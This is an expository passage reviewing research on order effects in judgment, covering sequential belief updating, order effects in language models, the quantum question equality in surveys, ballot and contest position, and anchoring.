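Suppose a juror starts at even odds, so her log odds are 0, and d is 0.8. An item of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 adds 1.39. When the next item arrives, she first multiplies this by d, which shrinks it to 1.11. The new item has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so she subtracts 1.39 and ends at −0.28, a probability of 0.43. If she sees the items in the reverse order, she ends at a probability of 0.57. Bayes' rule gives 0.50 in both orders.

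For any two items A and B, the final log odds are higher with B last than with A last by

$$(1-d)\,(\log L_B - \log L_A)$$

Only the difference in strength between the items matters, and two items that favor the same side can also differ in strength. This resembles the 1993 result that evaluation coding does not explain.

The same idea could explain why answering more often increases recency. If people discount the prior only when they state a new belief, each extra answer causes more discounting. Suppose there are eight pieces of evidence, like Qiao and Lagnado's, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 if it favours the prosecution or 1/2 if it favours the defence. With d at 0.8, someone who answers after every piece ends at 0.77 if the prosecution comes last and 0.23 if the defence does. Someone who answers once after each side ends at 0.64 or 0.36. Someone who combines all eight pieces in a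 single judgment shows no order effect.

Qiao and Lagnado's second study is harder to explain. Judging the first side piece by piece and the other as a set should give 0.76 or 0.24 in this example, so order should have mattered nearly as much as with eight answers. The participants may have made another mistake that hid the discounting. Their own estimates of the evidence, combined by Bayes' rule, implied a final belief of 0.70 with the defence last and 0.49 with the prosecution last, a primacy effect. Their actual final beliefs were 0.55 and 0.61. In both orders they ended closer to the last side's position than their estimates justified, as they would if they underweighted the prior, but the difference was significant only when the defence came last. Qiao and Lagnado suggest other explanations, including that people find it hard to estimate the strength of four items together.

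Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, tested the idea with longer sequences. Participants judged whether a hidden box contained mostly blue or mostly green beads. They saw eight beads from the box, one at a time, and moved a slider to show their belief before the first bead and after each one. The majority colour made up 51, 60 or 90 per cent of the beads. Earlier beads stayed on the screen, and participants could lose part of a $10 payment if their estimates were poor.

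The experimenters arranged the sequences in mirror-image pairs. One sequence had most of the beads that pointed to the correct box near the start, and its partner had them near the end. In the first study, with 151 participants, people finished more confident in the correct box when those beads came late, and the difference grew as the two orders became more lopsided. The best-fitting formula weighted the prior and the new bead separately. The prior weight was usually below 1, and people with lower weights tended to show more recency (rank correlation −0.60).

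Underweighting the prior also limits how confident a person can become. Each new bead adds a fixed amount to the log odds, but the person discards a fixed share of the existing log odds, so gains and losses eventually balance. Ashinoff and colleagues ran simulations with weights of 0.88 on the prior and 0.51 on new beads. In the 60 per cent condition, a person with these weights would never become more than about 85 per cent sure, however many green beads they saw in a row. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model with evaluation coding, such a run would bring belief ever closer to certainty. Eight beads are too few to show this limit directly, but participants tended to adjust their belief less when a bead agreed with a belief they already held strongly.

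A second study, with 116 people, reproduced the main results. It deliberately included people who scored high on a questionnaire about odd beliefs. Higher scorers tended to have lower prior weights, but the link was weak (a rank correlation of −0.25), and people with high and low scores showed similar amounts of recency.

Ashinoff and colleagues think that people discount the prior because they have only an imprecise sense of what they believed a moment ago. If so, discounting is sensible, just as it is sensible to give less weight to an imprecise measurement. People with a noisier sense of their own belief should also answer less consistently when they see the same beads again, and people with lower prior weights did. Inattention might produce the same correlation, but their analysis of response times and simulations of random errors did not support that explanation. The evidence is still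 correlational, because nobody made participants' beliefs more or less precise to see whether the weights changed.

Sarnoff's results fit this account less well. If everybody had a prior weight of 0.8, belief after four cards from the six-card decks should be about 66 per cent with the odd card second, 63 per cent with it third and 60 per cent with it last. Hogarth and Einhorn's model gives almost the same figures if each card has a value of 0.2 and both sensitivities are 1. Both theories predict that belief declines gradually as the odd card comes later, but Sarnoff found almost the same belief with the card second or third, and much lower belief with it last. Participants who started with a higher prior also kept taking it into account as they saw more cards, which led her to doubt that base-rate neglect matters much in sequences.

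The two experiments differed in length, material and analysis, so comparing them can't show which description is better. The average prior weight could be below 1 even if most people don't discount their prior at all and a few overreact. In that case the average would describe neither group, and a forecast based on it could be wrong for nearly everyone.

### Evidence spread over weeks

These experiments took minutes, but people often learn from experience over days. Rottman and Zhang (2025) compared the two timescales in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*. They asked people to imagine taking a medicine that might worsen arthritis pain or dizziness. In each of 24 episodes, participants learned on their phones whether they had taken the medicine and whether they had the symptom. The medicine had no effect in one half of the series and made the symptom much more likely in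 the other. Everyone did a short version, with episodes about 15 seconds apart, and a long version, with one episode a day. The analysis included 186 people.

Rottman and Zhang compared people who had the harmful half last with people who had it first. In the short version, none of five measures of the medicine's overall effect showed an order effect. In the long version, four of the five showed a recency effect. The clearest recency effect came from a question that explicitly asked for an average over all 24 days, so participants had not just taken the question to be about recent days. Most participants also noticed that the medicine's effect had changed.

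None of the five differences between the short and long versions was significant in the main analysis, so the study does not show that spreading evidence over weeks creates recency. Neither version showed the drift towards primacy that Hogarth and Einhorn predict in series of 17 or more items, which counts against their prediction. The test is indirect, however, because their model describes belief in a fixed hypothesis, and the strength of this medicine changed. Somebody deciding whether to keep taking it had good reason to give more weight to the recent days.

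### Language models

Several 2026 studies test whether order affects language models in the same way. A language model often receives all the evidence in one text and answers once, which corresponds to an end-of-sequence response. Preferring an answer because of its place in a list is a separate effect.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) examined models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The researchers supplied balanced evidence and changed only which side came first. When the supporting documents came first, the models generally stayed closer to the belief they had before reading, so the earlier documents had more influence.

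Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found that the direction of the order effect depends on the model. They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug increases a gene's activity in a certain type of cell, and ten experimental results, one strongly supporting the hypothesis and nine neutral. They put the strong result first, fourth, seventh or tenth, kept the others in the same order, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

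The researchers measured the difference in decibans, a logarithmic unit of odds. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which raises a belief of 50 per cent to about 56 per cent. The table compares the first position with the average of the three later ones, so a positive number means primacy. Qwen3 is an openly available model, and Ibis0 refers to three versions of it that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities on this kind of task. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

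| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

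Four models showed primacy, two showed recency, and any effect in GPT-5.6-sol was too small to detect. The effects were modest. The one in Claude Opus 5 would move a belief of 50 per cent by less than 2 points. But the nine other results were neutral, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when strong items conflict, which is when people's order effects are largest.

The Ibis0 classifier, which produces a number directly instead of writing an answer, had the best overall accuracy score but also the largest order effect. Writing out the reasoning shifted both Qwen3 and Ibis0 about half a deciban away from primacy. This brought the effect closer to zero in Qwen3 but turned slight primacy into slight recency in Ibis0, so reasoning does not reliably reduce order effects.

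In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked language models, including versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen, to estimate an unknown curve from a few points revealed one at a time. The models answered without written reasoning. Their confidence often fell before it recovered. It fell earlier when the most informative points came first, and it recovered least when a point that contradicted the others came late. The models could also end with different estimates when the same points came in a different order. Lei and Cooper gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating curves, and it ended in the same state whatever the order.

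A test that uses too few positions can miss order effects. Igoe and colleagues found that in the version of Ibis0 that answered without reasoning, the strong result raised belief about as much in the last position as in the first. If they had compared only those two positions, the model would have seemed insensitive to order.

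## The order of questions and of candidates

In a survey, answering one question can change the answer to the next. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* gives an example from a December 2008 poll of Americans. When interviewers asked people whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, 78 per cent said they were dissatisfied. The figure was 88 per cent when interviewers had just asked whether people approved of George W. Bush's work as president. The Bush question probably reminded people of his record just before they judged the country.

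An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. In experiments described in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. About 61 per cent said yes when this question came first, but only about 48 per cent did when it followed a question about a woman whose baby was likely to have a serious defect. Support for abortion in the case of a defect was nearly the same in both orders, at about 84 and 83 per cent. Not wanting another child may have seemed a weaker reason when compared with a serious defect.

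A third possibility is that people want their answers to be consistent. Schuman and Presser asked in 1980 whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country should do the same for American reporters. About 55 per cent would admit the Communist reporters when that question came first, and about 75 per cent when it came second. Support for admitting the American reporters fell from about 82 per cent when that question came first to 64 per cent when it came second. People who have just answered for one side's reporters find it awkward to answer differently for the other's. A similar pressure may affect people who judge two moral cases in a row.

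Survey researchers call the reporter result a consistency effect because the gap between the two items shrinks when each comes second. In a contrast effect the gap widens, as it did in the abortion experiment. These names describe the pattern of answers, which does not establish the cause. The first reporter question might have made people think about fairness, which they then applied to the second question without caring whether they looked consistent.

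### The Clinton–Gore poll

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. A random half heard the Clinton question first. When the question about a man came first, 50 per cent trusted Clinton and 68 per cent trusted Gore. When it came second, the figures were 57 and 60 per cent, so the gap between the two men fell from 18 points to 3.

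*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives the joint answers. Its table leaves out people who did not answer yes or no to the questions, so its totals differ from Gallup's percentages.

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.47% | 2.55% |
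| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| No to both | 28.86% | 21.30% |

Most of the order effect was in the first and last rows. Asking first about Gore, the more trusted man, moved about 7 per cent of people from "no to both" to "yes to both", and the number who gave mixed answers hardly changed.

### The quantum question equality

Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer had predicted that regularity from a theory. For two yes-or-no questions, A and B, their quantum question equality requires

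$$P(A_yB_y) + P(A_nB_n) = P(B_yA_y) + P(B_nA_n)$$

where the letters stand in the order of the questions, so that P(A_yB_y) is the share of people who say yes to A and then yes to B. The share who give the same answer to both questions must be equal in the two orders. In the poll it was 48.99 + 28.86 = 77.85 per cent with Clinton first and 56.25 + 21.30 = 77.55 per cent with Gore first.

The match is this close partly by chance. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so a gap of 3 or 4 points would also have been compatible with the equality.

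The equality allows order effects but restricts their form. If reversing the order raises "yes to both" by 7 points, "no to both" must fall by 7 points.

Wang and Busemeyer derived it from the mathematics of measurement in quantum mechanics. They represent a person's belief as an arrow of length 1, and each question as a pair of axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the axis for that answer. Once the person has answered, the arrow moves to that axis, and the next question starts from there.

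In their illustration, the arrow starts where it gives a 70 per cent chance of trusting Clinton and a 96 per cent chance of trusting Gore. The two yes axes are 45 degrees apart. After either answer to the first question, the arrow lies 45 degrees from both axes of the second, so whichever man comes second has a 50 per cent chance of a yes, and the initial gap between them disappears. With Clinton first, the share giving the same answer to both questions is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5, or 50 per cent. With Gore first, it is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5, which is also 50 per cent.

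The general proof is short. Let A and B now stand for the operations that project the arrow onto the yes answers, and 1 − A and 1 − B for those that project it onto the no answers. Projecting twice onto the same answer has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A. The probability of giving the same answer twice, with A first, depends on

$$ABA + (1-A)(1-B)(1-A) = 1 - A - B + AB + BA$$

and the right-hand side stays the same if A and B change places. AB need not equal BA, which is how the model can produce an order effect while keeping the equality. The derivation does not depend on the angle between the axes or on where the arrow starts. A researcher can therefore test the equality without first fitting the model to the data, which is rare in psychology. Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* warns that it probably can't be extended to three questions or to questions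 with more than two answers.

Busemeyer and Wang (2015) use the mathematics of quantum theory because it describes measurements that disturb what is being measured, and answering a question may disturb an opinion in a similar way. They state that their research does not depend on whether the brain is a quantum computer.

### Testing the equality

Wang and Busemeyer first checked four Gallup polls, each with a different kind of order effect. The table shows the share of respondents who said yes to each item when it came first and when it came second. In the poll on racial hostility, "yes" means the respondent thought many or almost all members of one group disliked the other.

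| Poll | First item | Second item | Same answer to both, in each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore trustworthy | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% | 78% and 78% |
| Gingrich and Dole trustworthy | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% | 60% and 59% |
| White hostility and black hostility | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% | 82% and 80% |
| Rose and Jackson for the Hall of Fame | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% | 66% and 81% |

The equality held in the first three polls, even though the poll on the politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole showed contrast and the poll on racial hostility showed an increase for both items. It failed badly in the poll on Pete Rose and Joe Jackson, two baseball players whom the sport had excluded from its Hall of Fame over gambling scandals.

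Wang and Busemeyer attribute the failure to the interviewers' script, which described each player's scandal before the question about him. People therefore heard new information between their two answers, but the derivation assumes that only the first answer changes their state. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could be counted as part of each question, leaving two longer questions with nothing between them, so the equality should still hold. Wang and Busemeyer could reply that a question that also teaches people something is not a pure measurement, but many ordinary survey questions do this. Unless researchers decide in advance which questions are too informative, this exception could excuse any failure.

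Wang and Busemeyer also ran two experiments, on racial hostility and affirmative action. The shares of mixed answers differed between the two question orders by 7.6 and 4.3 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with little more than 100 people in each order, the experiments could easily have missed a real violation of that size.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) later ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 people, and two laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014), 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup. The results strongly supported the equality.

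Under this pattern, if reversing the order raises the share who say yes to A and no to B, it should lower the share who say no to A and yes to B by the same amount. Busemeyer and Wang report a correlation of −0.82 between these two changes across the 70 surveys, with the points close to the predicted line. A survey with no order effect satisfies the equality automatically, so most of the evidence comes from the surveys in which order mattered.

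### Other explanations of the same pattern

Wang and colleagues wrote that no known constraint on human thinking would yield the equality. Other researchers soon found some that do.

The simplest explanation is that some people repeat their first answer. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2017), in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, show that a class of "repeat-choice" models yields the equality using ordinary probability, and that these models fit the surveys about as well as the quantum model does. Suppose 47 per cent of people trust both Clinton and Gore, 20 per cent trust neither, 28 per cent trust only Gore and 5 per cent trust only Clinton. Also suppose that two-thirds of each group report their opinions accurately, and the other third give the same answer to the second question as they gave to the first.

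A repeater who trusts only Gore says no twice when Clinton comes first and yes twice when Gore comes first. "Yes to both" therefore rises from 48.7 to 56.3 per cent when Gore comes first, while "no to both" falls from 29.3 to 21.7. These two shares add up to 78 per cent in either order, because repeaters always give the same answer twice and the order doesn't affect anyone else's answers. These invented opinions reproduce the whole Clinton–Gore table to within about 1.3 points.

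*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) formally proves that symmetric repetition satisfies the QQ equality. It also notes that a violation would rule out only the standard quantum model, since more general quantum models can violate the equality.

Simple repetition pulls each item's yes share towards the other's, so it can produce a consistency effect but not the contrast between Gingrich and Dole. It also can't explain the racial hostility poll, where belief in white hostility rose to 54 per cent when that item was asked second, although neither item had more than 46 per cent when asked first. A repeat-choice model needs further assumptions to cover these cases.

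Memory offers another explanation. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, suppose that people judge how likely something is by recalling a sample of relevant memories and counting those that fit. They sometimes misread a memory, with probability d. Memories they have just used are also easier to recall, and s is the chance that such a memory turns up again. The probability of a yes to A after B is then

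$$P_{BA}(A) = P_{*}(A) + s(1-2d)^2\,[\,P(A \wedge B) - P(A)P(B)\,]$$

where P∗(A) is the probability of a yes when A comes first. The term in square brackets is positive if A and B tend to be true together, negative if one tends to exclude the other, and zero if they are unrelated.

To derive the equality, Costello and Watts let a yes make a second yes more likely and a no make a second no more likely, by the same amount. Call that amount δ, and let a and b be the yes shares for the two questions when each comes first. The share giving the same answer twice is then

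$$ab + (1-a)(1-b) + \delta$$

in both orders. The misreading of memories is not essential to this result. What matters is that the push towards repeating an answer is equally strong for yes and no and for both questions.

This theory predicts the direction of the order effect in advance, whereas the quantum model has to estimate the relation between two questions from the effect. Costello and Watts tested the prediction on the data from Wang and colleagues. Their measure of how closely the questions were related had a correlation of 0.41 with the order effect overall, and 0.71 in the 17 surveys with the largest effects.

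That support is weaker than it looks. The measure of relatedness and the order effect both use the share who said yes to both questions, so the two would be somewhat correlated even if the theory were wrong. The equation also gives the same shift for both questions in a pair. People who trusted Clinton tended to trust Gore, so both men should have gained from coming second, but Gore lost about 9 points when he came second. Costello and Watts do have a broader argument in their favour, which is that random misreading explains why people's probability estimates obey some laws of probability on average and break others in a regular way. The quantum model does not explain both.

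*An ACT-R Model of Order Effects* uses ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thought. In the model, the first answer becomes part of the context in which a person searches memory for the second, so related memories come to mind more easily. The model produced order effects and usually came close to satisfying the equality. In a smaller set of cases the violations were moderate or large, depending on which memories the simulated person had. The equality is therefore a common result of remembering in this model, whereas the quantum model requires it to hold.

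Asking the same question twice could help distinguish these accounts. Suppose an interviewer asks about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the Gore question leaves the arrow halfway between yes and no on Clinton, so people should contradict their first answer half the time. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) argue that for many questions people would repeat their first answer, and that standard quantum models can't produce both this stability and an order effect.

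Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this with 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and report that the findings support the quantum account. However, people may change an answer because they are careless or have thought again, so we should expect some inconsistency under any theory. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) concedes that the early models lose information about earlier answers too quickly as each new question arrives, and reviews newer models that keep a record of those answers.

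The equality describes these surveys well, but it is now only weak evidence for the quantum model, because a strong tendency for people to repeat themselves, or to recall what they have just been thinking about, can produce the same totals. To choose between the theories, researchers need predictions on which the theories differ, such as which polls will show contrast and how often people will contradict themselves.

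### The previous candidate

When an interviewer assesses several applicants in a row, each one can affect how the next one looks. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2021), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied about 29,000 one-to-one interviews for a study grant. The assignment of applicants to interviewers and time slots was close to random, so strong applicants did not systematically follow weak ones.

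Interviewers rated an applicant lower when the other applicants they saw were stronger, and the applicant immediately before had an especially large influence. In the later version of the study, which also covers hiring, Radbruch and Schiprowski report a negative autocorrelation of up to 40 per cent in interviewers' votes, meaning that a yes to one person made a yes to the next less likely. The effect was large enough to distort final admission and hiring decisions.

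Radbruch and Schiprowski explain this as contrast. The interviewer judges each applicant against a benchmark made up of the people who come to mind, and the previous person comes to mind easily. If so, an ordinary applicant looks weak after an excellent one and strong after a poor one. This sequential contrast differs from the contrast assumption in Hogarth and Einhorn's model, which concerns evidence about a single hypothesis.

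Votes could also alternate because of the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes in a random series is due to end. In their 2016 paper *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, the economists Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse a case if they had granted the previous one. They attribute this to the fallacy. A judge who believes it expects a weak case after a strong one, and that expectation affects how the judge reads the file.

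Contrast and the gambler's fallacy predict different effects of the previous case. If contrast is the cause, the previous applicant's quality matters, so an outstanding applicant should hurt the next one's chances more than an applicant who barely earned a yes. If a simple gambler's fallacy is the cause, only the previous decision matters, so both should hurt the next applicant equally. Interviewers with a limited number of places also have a reason to avoid several yes votes in a row that involves no error of perception. All three explanations could also apply to people who rate many pairs of answers in sequence.

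### An advantage of place

A contrast effect depends on who came before, while an advantage of place depends only on the position. Suppose an interviewer takes 0.2 points off an applicant's score for every point by which the previous applicant was above average. An applicant who follows somebody two points above average loses 0.4, and one who follows somebody two points below gains 0.4. If the organisers draw the order at random many times, these gains and losses cancel out, and applicants in fifth place score the same on average as those in ninth. If applicants in ninth place still score higher on average, contrast with the previous applicant can't be the reason.

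Elections provide some of the best evidence on the effects of position, because some American states randomise or rotate the order of names on the ballot. In 1998 the political scientists Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick published a study of 118 races in Ohio, where the order changed from precinct to precinct. Order affected the vote in 48 per cent of the races, nearly always helping the candidate listed first, and the average advantage was about 2.5 percentage points. The advantage was larger when the ballot did not show the candidates' parties, when the race had received little publicity and when no incumbent was running.

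Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai reached a similar conclusion in their 2008 study of California, which orders the names on its ballots by a randomly drawn alphabet and then rotates them between districts. In general elections from 1978 to 2002, being listed first had no detectable effect on major-party candidates' vote shares. In races without party labels, it added about 3 percentage points. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, major-party candidates gained between 1 and 3 points, and some minor-party candidates doubled their share.

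These results suggest that position matters most to voters who have little other information. A voter who knows the parties can look for the one she supports, but someone facing a list of unfamiliar names for the school board may read down it and stop at the first acceptable one. This explanation is plausible, but the election returns show only how many votes each place received, not how people read the ballot.

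An advantage of 2 or 3 points changes the winner only in a close race. In a 2013 study of city council and school board elections in California, Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant measured how ballot order affects who wins. The order was random, but every voter in a race saw the same one. Candidates at the top of the ballot won office between 4 and 5 percentage points more often than they would have without an order effect. Rotating the names within a race spreads the advantage among the candidates.

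When people hear the options instead of reading them, the first option doesn't always have an advantage. Holbrook et al. examined telephone surveys with questions such as whether unemployment or crime was the more important problem. Earlier studies of such questions had found an advantage for the first option, an advantage for the last, or no effect. A result from printed ballots therefore can't be assumed to apply to a spoken list.

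In contests, later performers tend to do better. The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, a leading competition for classical musicians, draws lots to decide when each finalist plays. The economists Herbert Glejser and Bruno Heyndels found in 2001 that musicians who played later in the week, or later on a given evening, ranked higher. Because the order was drawn by lot, the better musicians can't have chosen the later slots. Ordinary contrast with the previous performer can't explain the result either, because over many years the players in late slots follow strong and weak performers equally often.

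In a 2005 paper on the Eurovision Song Contest, the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that later performers got higher scores, whether juries scored each song right after hearing it or waited until all the songs were over. Scores also rose with later places in figure skating, where judges mark each skater immediately. A fresher memory of the last performances can hardly explain marks given within minutes of each one. Judges may hold back their highest marks early on, in case somebody better is still to come. Drawing lots gives every performer the same chance of a late slot but does not remove the advantage of having one.

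## How a number seen first moves an estimate

Anchoring is the movement of a numerical estimate towards a number the person has just considered, called the anchor. In a typical experiment, some participants say whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres, and others compare it with 100 metres. Both groups then estimate its height, and the group given 800 metres tends to give higher estimates.

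An anchor comes from outside the person making the estimate, unlike the standing belief in Hogarth and Einhorn's model. It can shift people's estimates even when they know it is random.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, used a wheel of fortune to show that a number seen first can move an estimate. They spun the wheel in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10 and 45% in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

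A common measure of the effect is the anchoring index, from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. It divides the difference between the two groups' estimates (E) by the difference between their anchors (A):

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{E_{\text{high}} - E_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

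Jacowitz and Kahneman had a group of students estimate 15 quantities without any anchor. They then gave two other groups anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers, so the anchors were about equally extreme for every question. The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates under the high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors. It averaged 0.49. For the height of Mount Everest, the anchors were 2,000 and 45,500 feet and the median estimates were 8,000 and 42,550 feet, which gives an index of 0.79.

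The index depends partly on the experimenter's choice of anchors. If the wheel had stopped at 10 and 95 and the estimates had stayed the same, the index would have fallen to 0.24. The index also describes groups, not individuals, so a value of 0.5 based on average estimates could mean that everybody moved halfway towards the anchor, or that half the people copied it and the rest ignored it. Researchers have tried to measure each person's susceptibility, but Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that these measures don't work well.

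### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust in the right direction and stop too early. They found a similar effect when people produced the starting number themselves. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product, which some saw as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and others saw written from 1 to 8. Nobody could finish in that time, so the students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

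The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich looked for evidence that people adjust from a starting number. For example, somebody who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, because water freezes there, and work downwards. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they report that people described adjusting only when they had thought of the starting number themselves. In two further experiments, some participants nodded while they answered, meant to make them readier to accept a value, and others shook their heads. The nodders gave answers closer to the starting number, but again only when they had thought of it themselves. We would expect this if people consider one value after another until they find one they can accept.

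Epley and Gilovich's later paper, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), explains why the adjustment falls short. People stop adjusting at the first value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. If anything between −30 and −10 degrees seems plausible as vodka's freezing point, a person who starts at 0 will stop near −10.

Epley and Gilovich thought anchors supplied by an experimenter worked differently from those people come up with themselves, partly because rewards for accuracy didn't seem to help people move away from the supplied ones. Simmons and colleagues (2010) argued that people adjust from supplied anchors too. A person who wants to be accurate but doesn't know whether the answer is above or below the anchor may think harder and still not move further from it on average.

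Some of the evidence for adjustment comes from a 2005 experiment with 48 people, in which Epley and Gilovich found that a warning about anchoring made people adjust further from their own starting numbers. Norris (2019) reports three replications, with 207, 195 and 197 people, that did not consistently show this.

A more direct test uses time pressure. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, treat adjustment as a series of equal steps with a pause before each one. After time t, the person has moved

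$$\text{adjustment}(t) = \text{strength} \times \min\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{t}{\text{pause}} \right\rfloor,\ \text{number}\right)$$

where strength is the size of a step and number is how many steps the person takes before stopping. The brackets round down to whole steps. Somebody who runs out of time before the last step should finish closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 people.

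| Task | People | Time allowed | Anchoring | Stronger with less time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of rivers | 180 | About two minutes in all, or no limit | Yes | No |
| Distances between cities, marked on a line | 290 | 4 to 22 seconds each | Reversed | No |
| Number of letters in a grid, with two answers to choose from | 60 | 1 second, or no limit | None found | No |
| Classic general-knowledge questions | 368 | 7 seconds each, or no limit | Yes | No |

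In the river study, the estimates for rivers with high and low anchors differed by an average of 1,629 km under time pressure and 1,507 km without it. Chance could easily produce that 122 km gap. In the city study, a higher anchor led to lower estimates, perhaps because the line on the screen showed people where the anchor was and they moved too far from it. The letter study found no anchoring. The city and letter studies therefore provide little evidence about whether time pressure strengthens ordinary anchoring, and most of the evidence comes from the other two studies.

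Röseler and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust away from the anchor in one direction until they stop. They suggest that people may move back and forth, so extra time need not take them further from the anchor. A defender of the older theory could say that people under pressure adjusted faster instead of stopping earlier. The experimenter also supplied the anchors in all four studies, so they don't directly test Epley and Gilovich's claim about anchors that people come up with themselves.

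### The cost of thinking longer

Falk Lieder and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people stop adjusting an estimate when the expected gain in accuracy is no longer worth the time. Each adjustment makes the estimate more accurate on average, but later adjustments improve it less than early ones.

Suppose that an anchor is 40 units above the correct answer and that each adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error. The first adjustment reduces the error by 10 units, the second by 7.5, the third by about 5.6 and the fourth by about 4.2. If the time for one adjustment is worth 5 units of accuracy to the person, she should stop after three adjustments, about 17 units too high. If it is worth 3 units, she should make five adjustments and finish about 9 units too high. With another anchor 40 units below the answer, the anchoring index would be about 0.42 in the first case and 0.24 in the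 second. A real person doesn't know the correct answer, so Lieder's model uses the improvement she can expect.

The theory predicts that anchoring should grow gradually as the cost of time rises, even when the experimenter supplies the anchor. Lieder and colleagues found this in experiments that varied the cost of time. Röseler and colleagues object that the task was so unlike the usual ones that the effect may not have been anchoring. Their own results also fit the theory poorly, because it implies that people with only a few seconds should have to skip some worthwhile adjustments. The theory explains the bias if it is right, but it doesn't settle whether limited time excuses the bias.

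### Facts that fit the number

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different explanation in 1997, called the selective accessibility model. To decide whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than 800 metres, a person considers whether it might be that tall and recalls facts that fit, such as how it dwarfs the buildings around it. Those facts are still easy to recall when she estimates the height, so her estimate is too high.

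In one of Strack and Mussweiler's experiments, people compared the height or the width of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin with a given number of metres, and then estimated its height or its width. That number had more influence on the estimate when both questions were about the same dimension. If only the number itself influenced people, the dimension should not have mattered.

In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) found that people who compared New York's average annual temperature with a very high number later gave higher estimates for winter, but not for summer. On Strack's account, the high number made them think of hot days. They would have thought of hot days anyway when estimating the summer temperature, but not when estimating the winter temperature, so the comparison raised only the winter estimates. Other theories have trouble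 explaining this pattern, because if people had adjusted from the high number, or if it had changed how they used the temperature scale, the summer estimates should have risen too.

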